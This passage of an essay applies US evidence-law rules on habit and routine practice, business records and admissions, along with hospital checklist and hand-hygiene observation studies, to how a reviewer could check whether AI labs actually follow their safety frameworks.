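In his opening statement, Rosenburg's lawyer also told the jury about 29 people who had supposedly heard similar promises. None of them testified, and the judge told the jury to disregard the remark.

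Lincoln objected that its agents' statements to other people were evidence of other bad acts, which Rule 404 excludes. The Seventh Circuit disagreed. It found enough evidence of a routine practice among the agents to admit the testimony under Rule 406 as proof that Lincoln had acted the same way with Rosenburg. The jury had found the refusal to pay unreasonable and awarded the value of the policy, $12,112. Costs, legal fees and a penalty brought the total to about $28,000, and the appeals court added the costs of the appeal, which it called frivolous.

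The decision has limits as a model. Nobody counted how many sales talks the agents gave or in how many they made the promise. Two of Lincoln's agents swore they had explained the conditions, and the appeals court left the jury to decide who was telling the truth. The practice also mattered for a reason specific to insurance, because under Illinois law an insurer may lose the benefit of a written condition if its agents tend to waive it with management's knowledge.

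A similar pattern could develop at an AI lab if its framework requires a safety committee to approve every launch, but product managers routinely tell engineers to ship while the committee is still reading. The lab could not rebut evidence of this by producing the framework, just as Lincoln could not by producing its form. The reviewer would want witnesses in different positions, as in *Rosenburg*, where a customer, members of the audience and somebody inside the company all described the same thing. She would also ask whether anyone at the lab keeps a list of exceptions like Lincoln's, since that would show the lab knew about them.

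### Opinion and specific instances

Rule 406 as originally drafted had a second part, Rule 406(b), which said how a party could prove a routine. *Understanding Evidence* (Carolina Academic Press, 2018) reproduces it. A witness could give an opinion, or a party could show specific instances of the conduct, "sufficient in number to warrant a finding" that the habit or practice existed. The mailroom clerk gives an opinion if she says that the post always goes at four. If she goes through her log and describes what she did on each day in February, she is giving specific instances.

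Congress deleted the second part before the rules took effect. The House Judiciary Committee did not object to either method but thought courts should deal with the question case by case. *Understanding Evidence* still treats the deleted text as a sound guide, since most parties prove habit in one of these two ways. The deletion leaves room for other methods, and Daniel Capra, in *Advisory Committee Notes to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, suggests that a party might even prove a habit by reputation. He also warns lawyers that the drafters' note still describes the deleted part as if it were law.

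A well-placed witness giving an opinion can summarise thousands of occasions in a single sentence. Specific instances are easier to check, but they prove little unless someone knows how many other occasions there were. In *Wetherill* the judge thought the patients' testimony relatively unimportant, because each could describe only one consultation, while a doctor could describe all of his. He also noted that courts have often found a routine practice on the word of one or two witnesses.

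The drafters' note required an opinion to rest on what the witness had perceived. *Mason v. Midland Funding LLC* (Eleventh Circuit, 2020) shows how this works when an outside contractor does part of the job. Companies wanted to hold two credit-card customers to an arbitration agreement that they said had come in the post. For Carter Mason's card, a senior vice president at Bluestem, the firm that serviced the account, declared that Bluestem had sent Mason's details to a printer, which used another company to sort the packets and hand them to the postal service. The court accepted what he said about Bluestem but not about the other two firms, because he worked for neither and had not reviewed their records. For the second customer's card, the court accepted the evidence of an analyst at the bank, who had checked her own employer's records. They showed that the bank had mailed the card with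 the agreement enclosed.

The Fifth Circuit's *Rummans v. HSBC Bank USA* (2026) at first looks inconsistent with this. A homeowner who had lost his house denied receiving letters from his mortgage servicer. The other side's only witness, Kevin Payne, worked for the company that had bought the servicer, but had never worked for the servicer itself. He did not know exactly how the servicer's mailing contractor got letters to the postal service. But he had looked at hundreds of the servicer's files, and he explained that the contractor added a barcode to a letter only when mailing it. The copies in the homeowner's file had barcodes. The Fifth Circuit held in August that this was enough.

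The cases differ mostly in what came back from the contractor. Bluestem could show only that it had asked for a mailing, while the mortgage company had a mark on its own copies that, according to Payne, appeared only if the mailing had happened. Several AI labs also rely on contractors, sending models to outside evaluators before launch. A lab's head of policy can truthfully say that the lab sends every major model out for testing, but this proves only that the lab sent the model. To prove that anyone tested it, a reviewer needs the evaluator's report or someone who worked on the evaluation.

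At a lab, the best person to give an opinion is probably someone who handles every launch, such as a release manager. A researcher who tests for biological risks may know that work far better, but doesn't see what the cybersecurity team does. A chief executive has authority over everything but sees very little of it first-hand. Before asking any of them what usually happens, the reviewer should ask how many launches they took part in and what they saw.

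In *Mason*, the Bluestem executive tried to show what Mason had agreed to online by attaching a template "in a substantially similar form" to the web page of that date. The court refused to infer from a similar page what Mason had seen on his screen. A lab that answers a reviewer's request for its launch reviews with a blank form has likewise supplied only a template.

### Insiders

Some practices appear in no manual, and the people who know about them have reasons to keep quiet. The Eighth Circuit considered one such practice in *Maynard v. Sayles* (1987). James Maynard said Kansas City police officers had beaten him while he was asleep in bed. The officers said he had tried to escape. To undermine their story, Maynard called Cynthia Stein, who had served in the same force for more than three years, sometimes alongside three of the defendants. She would have described an unwritten "code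 of silence", under which officers who saw a colleague use excessive force would discuss it only to support the colleague's account. The trial judge excluded her testimony.

Three appeal judges ordered a new trial. They held that Stein's years in the force gave her the personal knowledge she needed, and that one witness could be enough, since few officers would testify to such a practice. Stein was suing the department herself, and the officers' lawyer said she was biased. The judges answered that officers with complaints might be the only ones willing to speak. They allowed Stein to cast doubt on the officers' account, but not to testify that the force routinely beat suspects, because she had shown no basis for that claim. They also barred her from telling the jury how colleagues had punished her for breaking the code, because they thought this too prejudicial.

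The full court later vacated the panel's decision, so a lawyer could not rely on *Maynard* as good law. Its reasoning is still useful but has a gap. Few people will come forward whether or not a secret practice exists, so the shortage of witnesses explains why there is only one without making her any more reliable. Her testimony is stronger if it includes details that somebody else can check, such as dates, names and documents.

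The closest parallel to Stein's position at an AI lab arose in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

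Neither account settles whether OpenAI follows its safety framework, because the dispute is about how three people handled information. Those three could still be valuable witnesses to routine practice, since safety researchers see tests that outsiders don't. A reviewer should ask them what they saw for themselves and how often, which is what *Maynard* would have allowed Stein to describe. Their dismissal gives OpenAI an obvious way to attack their credibility, so the reviewer should hear them but check what they say against records.

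The dismissals may also affect what a reviewer can infer from the staff who remain. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the case had chilled open disagreement over safety. If they are right, a lack of complaints from inside OpenAI is weaker evidence of compliance than it was in September, though little has changed if OpenAI is right. A reviewer can't tell from outside who is right, but she can reduce the risk of being misled by interviewing people in private and also talking to those who left before October.

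Under California's SB 53, a developer may not punish employees who work on critical safety incidents for reporting to the Attorney General, federal authorities or managers. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The protection does not cover reports to an outside evaluator. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. A reviewer can ask for the reports and for records of what managers did about them.

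### Records and gaps in records

A log kept at the time can preserve details that witnesses later forget. But a log entry that reads "tests completed, 4 June" is hearsay if it is offered to prove that the tests were completed, because it is a statement made outside court. Courts usually exclude hearsay because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made the statement. Rule 803(6) makes an exception for business records. The record must date from around the time of the event, and its information must come from someone with knowledge. The business must have kept the record in the course of its regular activity, and making such records must have been its regular practice. A custodian or another qualified witness can testify that the record meets these conditions. The other side can still keep the record out by showing that its source or the way it was made is untrustworthy.

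The qualified witness need not have written the record. In *Rummans* the Fifth Circuit pointed out that Payne could introduce letters from a company he had never worked for, because the main question under the rule is whether the records are reliable. So somebody who knows how the lab keeps its test logs can explain them, and a reviewer doesn't have to find the engineer who ran a test two years ago.

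The exception does not cover everything a company writes down. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway wanted to use a statement its train driver had given after a collision. The Supreme Court refused because the railway had taken the statement with a lawsuit in mind, not as part of running trains. The same distinction is useful at a lab. Engineers need evaluation logs to do their work, so they have reason to keep them accurate. A compliance summary is written to persuade somebody, so a reviewer should trace it back to the logs.

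Rule 803(7) covers the reverse situation, where a missing record suggests that something did not happen. If the mailroom's franking log has an entry for every working day in March except the 3rd, the customer can use the gap to argue that no post went out that day. Similarly, if a lab stored test results for eleven models but has none for the twelfth, the gap suggests that it did not test the twelfth. Anyone who relies on a missing record must first prove another routine, that the business regularly kept records of that kind. Here too, the other side can point to signs that the gap is untrustworthy.

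A record may also have been lost or destroyed. In *Magazine v. Commissioner* (1987), Judge Gerber of the US Tax Court had to decide whether the IRS had mailed a tax notice in March 1983. The clerk responsible, Laura Nothstein, did not remember it, but she could describe what she did with every notice, from typing it and writing the certified mail number on it to having the post office stamp the log. The IRS's copy of the log had been destroyed, and the post office routinely destroyed its own records after two years. Gerber agreed that Nothstein's testimony was admissible under Rule 406 but held that it could not prove the mailing by itself. Her testimony would have shown that the log was reliable, but without the log the IRS had no direct evidence that the notice ever left the building, and it lost.

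Part of the reason applied only to the Tax Court, whose power to hear a case depends on the date of mailing, but the court's approach has lasted. In 2025 The Tax Adviser's *Tax Court addresses dueling motions to dismiss* still described the IRS's options as documentary evidence of mailing or evidence of its mailing practices corroborated by direct testimony. The Fifth Circuit does not require independent corroboration, though Payne had the barcoded letters as evidence. A reviewer who wants to know whether a lab ran a particular test should follow the Tax Court where she can, because a description of what the team normally does is a poor substitute for the test's output.

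Other records can sometimes make up for an incomplete one. The Federal Circuit described an earlier Tax Court case, *Coleman v. Commissioner*, in which the IRS's mailing log for the disputed notice was incomplete. The IRS produced the notice itself, evidence of its usual procedure, and the logs immediately before and after the incomplete one, which staff had filled in properly. The Tax Court accepted this as proof of mailing. If a lab's log for one launch is incomplete, the logs for the launches before and after it will often show whether the gap was an accident or whether staff routinely left gaps.

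Labs keep many records that could serve in this way:

| Record | What it can show | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation logs and output files | Which tests staff ran, on which version of the model, and when | The tests may have been too easy, or the version may differ from the one the lab released |
| Sign-offs | Who approved a launch, and when | People can sign without reading |
| Access records | Whether the person who signed had opened the results, and who could reach the model's weights | Someone may have learned the results in a meeting instead |
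| Code history | When engineers switched on a safeguard or changed a threshold | Engineers can alter the date on a change, so the server's own log is safer |

The records are most informative when compared with each other. Suppose a lab's framework requires a decision-maker to consider the test results before approving a launch. The lab produces a complete set of results and a signed approval, but the approval was signed on Monday night and the output files date from Tuesday afternoon. Each record looks fine alone, so only someone who compared the dates would notice the departure from the framework. Access records can expose a subtler departure, in which the approval was signed after the results came in but nobody opened the file in between.

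Who creates the record also matters. A server logs the time of a test run automatically, while a checklist depends on a person who may tick every box at the end of a busy week. Studies in other fields have found that such checklists overstate compliance, so a reviewer should prefer the server log where both exist. The reviewer should also ask early how long the lab keeps its data. Magazine filed her petition three and a half years after the date on the notice, and by then the post office's records were long gone. Internal chat messages may disappear much sooner.

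### What companies say about themselves

A lab's own statements are the evidence that outsiders can get most easily, but the law treats them differently depending on who offers them. Under Rule 801, a party may use its opponent's statements against it despite the hearsay ban. This includes statements that a company's employees made about matters within their jobs while they worked there. An engineer's message telling a colleague that the team skipped a test could therefore be evidence against the lab. If the engineer resigned and then told a journalist the same thing, the statement would fall outside this rule, and the engineer would probably have to testify. A company generally can't use the rule to introduce its own favourable statements, such as a blog post announcing that it never skips tests.

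A reviewer can likewise accept Anthropic's admission that it finished one round of evaluations three days late, without treating its silence about other rounds as proof that they were on time. The admission may be most useful as a lead. A company can know that it was three days late only if it keeps dates, so the reviewer can ask for the dates of every other round.

She should also consider what happens to labs that admit their lapses. Rule 407 stops a party from using repairs made after an accident to prove that the owner was at fault, and courts have applied the idea to changes in company rules. One reason is that people would delay safety improvements if every improvement counted against them. Similarly, if reviewers rank a lab that publishes its shortfalls, such as missed deadlines, below one that publishes nothing, labs will soon stop publishing them. A fairer tally would record how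 each departure came to light and give a lab credit for the ones it found itself.

Internal documents that contradict a public statement carry more weight than an admission, because nobody wrote them for the public. The best-known recent test is *SEC v. SolarWinds*. SolarWinds makes software for managing computer networks, and in 2020 it emerged that hackers had used one of its products to break into customers' systems, including those of US government agencies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and its head of information security in October 2023. SolarWinds had published a security statement on its website describing good practice on passwords and access controls. The SEC alleged that employees' presentations and messages from the same years described serious failures in both.

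In July 2024 Paul Engelmayer, a federal judge in New York, dismissed most of the case. He rejected the claims about blog posts and press releases because their praise of the company's security was too general to mislead an investor. He let the fraud claims about the security statement go ahead because the statement described specific practices, and the internal documents, as the SEC presented them, contradicted it. In November 2025 the SEC dropped the rest of the case, and it cannot bring the same claims again.

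So no court ever decided whether the security statement was false. When Engelmayer ruled, he had to assume that the facts in the complaint were true, and SolarWinds never had to answer them at trial. The ruling supports the modest point that a company can face a fraud claim when it describes a specific practice in public and its own staff describe the opposite in private. The SEC's withdrawal doesn't undo that reasoning, but it leaves open whether the evidence would have proved the claim.

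The difficulty at a trial would have been proving the routine from the documents. A message in which an engineer complains about one shared password describes a single departure. A presentation in which a manager tells executives that a control is generally not working is an opinion about the routine, from someone whose job is to know. Security staff also write often about faults, because finding them is their job, and rarely report that a control worked normally. A reviewer who searches a lab's messages for "skipped" will have the same problem. She will find the skipped tests that somebody mentioned, but she will need the evaluation logs to find out how many tests the lab ran.

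## Checking records against direct observation

Hospital researchers have checked the accuracy of completed records by watching staff at work, in person or through cameras and sensors, and comparing what they saw with what staff wrote down. No AI lab appears to have published a similar comparison, so the hospital studies are the closest guide to how far a reviewer should discount a lab's own records.

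### Surgical checklists

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a checklist for surgical teams to go through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. It includes the patient's identity, allergies and the sponge count.

Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, found that staff at a children's hospital often skipped items. In most operations they went through only 4 of 13. The researchers blamed the way the hospital had introduced the checklist. Several of them also worked on a follow-up, Rogers, Kao and colleagues (2014), *Multifaceted interventions improve adherence to the surgical checklist*. The hospital's rate of using the checklist looked acceptable, but it didn't show how much of the checklist teams completed. Trained observers watched 144 operations and saw teams carry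 out 30 per cent of the checkpoints. No team completed them all.

Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, went further and compared the record with a video of the same operation. They studied 45 gynaecological operations in one theatre at Copenhagen University Hospital between August and October 2021. The local checklist had 28 items, which a nurse ticked off on a computer. The researchers counted an item as done if somebody said it aloud at the right stage. By that standard, teams completed 47 per cent of the items on average, while the records showed 89 per cent. The gap varied a great deal from item to item:

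| Checklist item | Done on video | Ticked in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, before the anaesthetic | 45 of 45 | 39 of 45 |
| Procedure, before the incision | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Whether the patient needs antibiotics | 5 of 45 | 31 of 45 |
| Surgical site marked | 0 of 45 | 29 of 45 |
| Team members introduce themselves | 3 of 45 | 43 of 45 |
| Needles, instruments and sponges counted | 15 of 36 | 42 of 42 |

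Some of these ticks were false. The video showed no final-stage check in nine operations, but the records lacked one in only three, so in at least six operations somebody recorded a check that never took place.

Other ticks are easier to defend. Staff counted the sponges and confirmed the count aloud in every operation, but often more than ten minutes before the surgeon began closing the wound, which the researchers treated as too early. Staff also tested the anaesthesia machine without announcing it, and the researchers marked that as not done because the checklist is partly meant to make people talk to each other. The size of the gap between the record and the observations therefore depends on how one defines the required response and its deadline. In six operations the nurse left the identity box blank although the team had confirmed who the patient was, so the record understated compliance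 with that step.

The pattern of ticks also suggests that somebody was ticking the boxes in a block, although Møller and colleagues don't say so. In 31 of the 45 operations, the record of the first stage was nearly perfect, with 12 of its 15 items ticked every time. On the video, people's habits were much less regular. Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014) describe a similar problem in *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*. They interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists, and report that the checklist was "often inaccurately documented as complete".

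We can't work out how far to discount records in general from 45 operations in one theatre, and it would be silly to halve an AI lab's reported compliance because of them. But the same errors could easily occur at a lab. A launch form might show that staff finished all the safety evaluations when they had left one out. Or, like a surgical team counting the sponges too soon, staff might have run every evaluation on an early version of the model and then kept training it, so that the form was accurate only for a version the lab never released.

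### High reported use in Ontario

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry published the percentage of operations in which each hospital said it had used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, found that the province's hospitals reported 92 per cent in the three months before publication began and never less than 98 per cent afterwards. The rise may reflect better practice, but it may also reflect a change in how hospitals filled in their records, because publication gave them a reason to report a higher figure.

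The researchers compared 109,341 operations in the three months before each of 101 hospitals adopted the checklist with 106,370 in the three months after. After adjustment for differences between patients, the share of patients who died in hospital or within 30 days fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Complications barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. In the WHO study that made the checklist famous, however, deaths in hospital had fallen from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent.

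One possible explanation, which Urbach and colleagues take seriously, is that compliance was poor despite the high figures. Ontario required no formal team training. They cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39 per cent of operations, and where the odds of death fell only for patients in those operations. They acknowledge that this comparison overstates the checklist's benefit. In an emergency, for example, a team has less time for checklists and the patient is more likely to die anyway. The other explanation is that the checklist does less good than the early studies suggested.

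The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, objected that three months of data was too little, especially since a fifth of the operations were eye surgery, which hardly anyone dies from. It also argued that self-reported compliance bears little relation to actual compliance. The first objection is only partly right, because the study's margin of error runs from a 20 per cent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 per cent increase. That range is consistent with a modest benefit but not with the near-halving of deaths in the WHO study.

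Nobody in the Ontario study watched an operation, so the result can't show how much of the reported compliance was real. Deaths are too indirect a measure of compliance. A lab's safety record is an even worse measure, because the catastrophes that safety frameworks address are far rarer than deaths after surgery. A reviewer who sees ten releases without a disaster learns almost nothing about whether staff ran the tests.

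### Going through the motions

Staff can also carry out a step without achieving its purpose. In Copenhagen, the check before the incision had eight items, and the typical team took about 42 seconds to complete it. On average, roughly a quarter of the people in the room were busy with something else.

Researchers who score quality as well as completion get much lower figures. Singer, Molina and Li (2016) sent trained observers into operating theatres and found that teams used the checklist as intended in only 3 per cent of cases. The trade publication Periop Leader summarised a study of 591 operations in which staff adhered to about 96 per cent of items but completed only 77 to 80 per cent purposefully. Purposeful completion was slightly lower in operations that were delayed, typically by missing or broken equipment, while adherence was about the same with or without delays.

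At an AI lab, the equivalent is an evaluation too brief to reveal what a model can do. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in every twenty attempts. A team that lets it try once has a 95 per cent chance of seeing it fail. A team that allows a hundred independent attempts has a less than 1 per cent chance of seeing no successes. Both teams can truthfully record that they tested the model before release. Anthropic admitted a related weakness in some of its evaluations in 2024. A reviewer should therefore ask how many attempts the model had, how long each lasted and what tools it could use, as well as whether the test took place.

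Perfunctory use of checklists can be reduced. After finding poor adherence at baseline, Rogers and colleagues tried safety workshops, report cards, and a checklist redesigned with the staff who used it. Over two years, the share of checkpoints that teams carried out rose from 30 to 78 and then to 96 per cent. The share of operations with every checkpoint complete rose from zero to 19 and then to 61 per cent.

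Those last two figures, 96 and 61 per cent, describe the same operations. Because each operation had 14 checkpoints, a small failure rate per checkpoint still left about two operations in five with at least one missed. A lab could likewise report that staff completed 96 per cent of its required safety steps even though two launches in five had missed at least one. Which figure matters depends on the steps, but if missing any one of them leaves the model open to misuse, the reviewer should count the launches in which staff completed every step.

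In *Surgical Checklist Implementation Project*, Mayer, Sevdalis and Rout studied five British hospitals, where teams completed the whole checklist in 62 per cent of cases. The odds of a complication were over 40 per cent lower in those cases. This is consistent with incomplete checks doing little good, but teams may also be more likely to finish the checklist when an operation is going smoothly.

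### When somebody is watching

Direct observation also has a problem, because people behave better when they are watched. Researchers call this the Hawthorne effect. Hospital hand-washing shows it unusually clearly because a dispenser can count how often it is used when no observer is present.

Srigley, Furness and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, monitored two units of a Canadian hospital for eight months. According to the University Health Network's press release (2014), tags on the dispensers sent an ultrasound signal each time someone pressed the lever. The same system tracked the hospital's hand-hygiene auditors. Dispensers within sight of an auditor recorded 3.75 uses an hour, compared with 1.48 for dispensers out of sight at the same time. In the few minutes before an auditor arrived, the rate was 1.50, so the auditors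 hadn't just arrived at busy times. The rate rose in the hallways but did not change significantly inside patients' rooms.

Michael Gardam, one of the researchers, concluded in the press release that "our posted rates are not nearly as high as we think they are". He still thought auditors were useful for drawing attention to hand-washing. The study counted lever presses, though, so it couldn't measure how often people failed to clean their hands when they should have.

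In a study in a São Paulo intensive care unit, infrared sensors detected the occasions that called for clean hands, so compliance could be calculated as a share of those occasions. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports that in the study's second phase, human observers recorded 65 per cent compliance and the sensors recorded 71 per cent over the same periods. With no observer present, the sensors recorded 40 per cent across 26,421 occasions. Some of the drop may come from differences between shifts, since the sensors ran day and night. Faulty equipment is an unlikely explanation, because the observers and sensors roughly agreed when both were recording.

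For *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* (Rahe, Exner and Kruse, 2026), a student openly observed a German intensive care unit in ten sessions of two and a half hours. Staff cleaned their hands on 70 per cent of the occasions when WHO guidance called for it. Dispensers were used 3.9 times per patient per hour while the student was there, but only 2.6 times at the same hours on other days. The researchers estimated true compliance at 53 per cent, though their published dispenser rates would put it nearer 47. The improvement ended as soon as the student left. A well-known hygiene specialist had recorded 80 to 85 per cent in the same unit over the years, so the observer's standing may also matter.

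The researchers drew an uncomfortable conclusion: staff knew exactly what to do and did it when somebody was checking. More training would not help much with that. (Urbach and colleagues suspect that the same effect inflated the early checklist studies, because those hospitals knew that researchers were following their results.)

A lab's staff might similarly run every evaluation carefully for a launch that an outside reviewer attends, then rush a minor update the following month. The reviewer's account of the launch would be accurate, but the launch would not be a fair sample of the lab's routine. The risk is greatest where the lab chooses which launch she sees.

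### Observers who cannot punish

Airlines have tried to reduce this distortion by changing what pilots stand to lose. In a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), a trained observer sits in the spare cockpit seat on ordinary flights and notes the difficulties the crew meets, the mistakes they make and how they deal with both. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, says the University of Texas developed the method with government money. ICAO published a manual for it, *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002).

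The audit's rules are meant to make it safe for crews to be honest. The Flight Safety Foundation lists ten features of the audit, including voluntary participation, anonymous and confidential data, and no punishment based on the data. Management and the pilots' association sponsor the audit together and check the data together afterwards. The airline also sets targets for improvement and tells its pilots the results. A conventional line check, by contrast, is a test that a pilot can fail, so it tends to show how the pilot flies under examination.

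*Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003) dates the first audit of this kind to 1996, at Continental Airlines, which used the findings to set targets for improvement. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, says the approach has since spread to maintenance, air traffic control and other work. The paper's main lesson is that threats and errors are part of normal flying, and that what matters is how crews manage them. A reviewer who applied this lesson to an AI lab would record errors that staff managed separately from errors that nobody caught. For example, if an engineer ran a test with the wrong settings, noticed, and reran it before launch, the reviewer would record a managed error.

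LOSA probably doesn't remove the Hawthorne effect, since the observer still sits behind the pilots, and crews who dislike the idea can decline. Because the audit is anonymous, it can describe how an airline's crews usually fly but can't establish what one crew did on the night of an accident. At an AI lab, this kind of audit would also conflict with enforcement. Staff may speak freely to an observer who can't harm them, but California's Attorney General can sue a lab for breaking its framework, and the lab's lawyers will worry that the observer's notes could be used against it.

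### What a lab's machine logs add

Much of the work at an AI lab happens on computers that keep logs anyway, whereas a nurse who walks past a dispenser without using it leaves no trace unless somebody has fitted a sensor. A reviewer who doubts a tick on a launch form can look for the test's output, so an outright false tick is much easier to catch than it was in Copenhagen. She can also examine launches that took place before anybody knew she was coming, while a hospital auditor can observe only what happens during the visit.

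The Canadian dispensers counted uses but not the occasions when someone should have used them and didn't. A lab's evaluation log likewise lists the tests that ran but not those that should have run and didn't. To find the missing tests, the reviewer needs a separate list of models, preferably from the systems that deploy them. The safety team's own list will omit any model that nobody told the team about.

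Logs also reveal little about attention or judgement. Aviation has had the same problem for decades. In a comparison of methods reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, a safety specialist at IranAir and a co-author argued that flight recorder data can't identify how a crew behaved or the circumstances they were working in. Similarly, a server log can show that a committee member had the test results open for nine minutes, but not whether she understood them or felt able to object.

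A lab could record its launch meetings, as Copenhagen recorded its operations. Staff there had agreed to the filming and had worked with the cameras for nearly a year, yet they said fewer than half of the items aloud, so evidently not everyone follows procedure just because familiar equipment is recording them. People in a launch meeting might be more guarded than surgeons, however, because a recording of their doubts about a model could later be evidence against their employer.

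## How many occasions courts require, and how consistent they must be

A reviewer who has reliable records for a run of launches still has to decide whether they show a routine. The drafters of Rule 406 offered two tests. The first, adequacy of sampling, is whether the evidence covers enough occasions, from a wide enough range, to represent the rest. The second, uniformity of response, is how often the same trigger led to the same act. The mailroom clerk's evidence passes both tests, because she was there every working day for six years and always emptied the tray at four. Evidence from a temp who worked there for one week would fail on sampling, even if the tray was emptied at four every day that week. Evidence from a clerk who remembered the post going at four on some days, at noon on others and sometimes not at all would fail on uniformity.

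The drafters set no number for either test because they thought precise standards "cannot be formulated". Ginsberg and Mundy's *Force of Habit?* lists other questions the rule leaves open, including how often conduct must occur, how closely one instance must resemble the next, and whether the person must act without thinking.

Judges have mostly declined to say how many occasions they require. In the Fifth Circuit's *Reyes v. Missouri Pacific Railroad Company* (1979), a train had run over Joel Reyes as he lay on the tracks. He said an attacker had knocked him unconscious. The railway said he had passed out drunk, citing his four convictions for public intoxication in three and a half years. The court held that four were too few to show a habit of drinking to excess, and expressly refused to say how many would have been enough.

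That refusal makes sense because the same count can be nearly all of the relevant occasions or hardly any of them. Four launches might be everything a lab released in a quarter, while four letters would be a tiny fraction of what a mailroom sends in that time.

### The limestone case

The fullest account of what is required to prove a company's routine is in the Fifth Circuit's *Mobil Exploration and Producing U.S., Inc. v. Cajun Construction Services, Inc.* (1995). For seven years, Cajun supplied limestone for the oil company Mobil's operations in southern Louisiana. Mobil ordered loads of 14 or 24 cubic yards, Cajun billed by the yard, and Mobil paid. After receiving information suggesting that the loads were short, Mobil audited Cajun and found that Cajun had discarded every document identifying a particular delivery to Mobil. Only the records of Cajun's purchases from its own suppliers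 remained.

Mobil relied on evidence of more than 3,400 loads that Cajun had collected from suppliers' yards, for its own use and for customers in general, including scale tickets showing the limestone's weight. Small trucks typically left with about 14 tons and large ones with about 25. At the trial court's rate of 1.42 tons to the cubic yard, those loads were 9.86 and 17.61 cubic yards, or 30 and 27 per cent less than Mobil had ordered. The evidence on the conversion rate varied, but even at the lowest figure, about 1.2 tons, neither size of truck would have carried a full load.

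This evidence could prove something about Mobil's deliveries only if Cajun loaded its trucks the same way in its own yards, where it said Mobil's limestone came from. Cajun's own witnesses gave evidence that it did. Tommy Angelle, a co-owner, testified that a 24-yard load would look the same in either place, and a driver speaking for the other drivers agreed.

Cajun answered that its staff used a loader with a "3-yard bucket" and counted the bucketfuls. Mobil had evidence that the bucket held at most 2.3 yards. If so, eight bucketfuls came to at most 18.4 yards instead of 24, and a worker who counted perfectly would still have sent out a short load every time. A lab's staff could likewise run a required test before every launch and get the wrong answer every time because the test was too easy.

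Mobil lost at trial. The judge, sitting without a jury, refused to award money on something "predicated upon a habit". The judge accepted the records as proof of what an average Cajun truck carried, but not as proof that the trucks sent to Mobil had carried the same, and considered limestone delivered to anybody else irrelevant.

The Fifth Circuit reversed. The trial judge had refused to infer how Cajun loaded trucks for Mobil from how it loaded trucks in general, an inference that Rule 406 permits. The judge had also applied the rule unevenly. Angelle didn't remember any particular delivery, so the finding that Mobil's limestone came from Cajun's own yards depended on his account of what Cajun routinely did. If Mobil could prove a routine of short loading at both kinds of yard, the judge could infer without further evidence that Mobil's loads were short, and could use averages to work out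 what Cajun owed. The appeals court sent the case back for the judge to weigh all the evidence, without finding that Cajun had short-loaded anything.

The Fifth Circuit also stated a general rule that showing what a company did on a few occasions is not enough, and neither is showing only how it treated the party suing it. That party must show "regularity over substantially all occasions or with substantially all other parties" in similar transactions. The trial judge had wanted Mobil to stick to the loads that went to Mobil, but under this rule Mobil needed evidence of the loads that went elsewhere to prove a routine. Similarly, an outside evaluator who has tested three of a lab's models knows how the lab treated her, but she also needs to know about the launches for which the lab used another evaluator or none.

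"Substantially all" leaves room for an occasional departure. Weeks (2005), in *Rule 406 Habit Evidence*, a set of notes for fellow North Carolina judges, also says that a practice need not be invariable, but must be followed often enough to be fairly uniform. Schroeder (1998), in *Evidence of Habit and Routine Practice*, is stricter and writes that "Unvarying regularity is the key." Neither gives a percentage. A safety step that a lab's staff complete nineteen times in twenty would probably meet Weeks's standard but not Schroeder's.

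### Why the total matters so much

*Rule 406* (1994), an article on Colorado's version of the rule, describes a hypothetical golfer who licks his ball for luck after sinking an especially long putt and later falls ill, apparently from pesticide. Members of his club have seen him do it many times. How much their testimony helps the club's lawyers also depends on how many long putts he sank without licking the ball.

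Many attempts to prove a routine fail because they don't show enough occasions or enough consistency. In the Seventh Circuit's *Simplex, Inc. v. Diversified Energy Systems, Inc.* (1988), Simplex sued after Diversified cancelled its orders for generators and other equipment. Diversified wanted to show that Simplex routinely delivered late and built defective goods. It referred to "numerous examples" from other contracts but never said how many. Simplex had been in business since 1934 and, in the court's view, had obviously been a party to hundreds of contracts. The Seventh Circuit upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the evidence, partly because Diversified had not tried to compare the bad contracts with the good ones. Twenty late deliveries would look like a routine across 22 contracts but like ordinary bad luck across 800.

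The same reasoning decided two other business cases. In *G.M. Brod & Co. v. U.S. Home Corp.*, a 1985 Eleventh Circuit case that the Seventh Circuit quoted, one witness described instances from personal experience, but U.S. Home had dealt with thousands of small subcontractors under contracts that differed a good deal. In *United States v. West*, a 1994 case that the Fifth Circuit cited in *Mobil*, the evidence was too thin beside thousands of the defendant's other dealings. (By contrast, the *Mobil* opinion cites *Rosenburg* as a case in which identical behaviour with 29 applicants was enough.)

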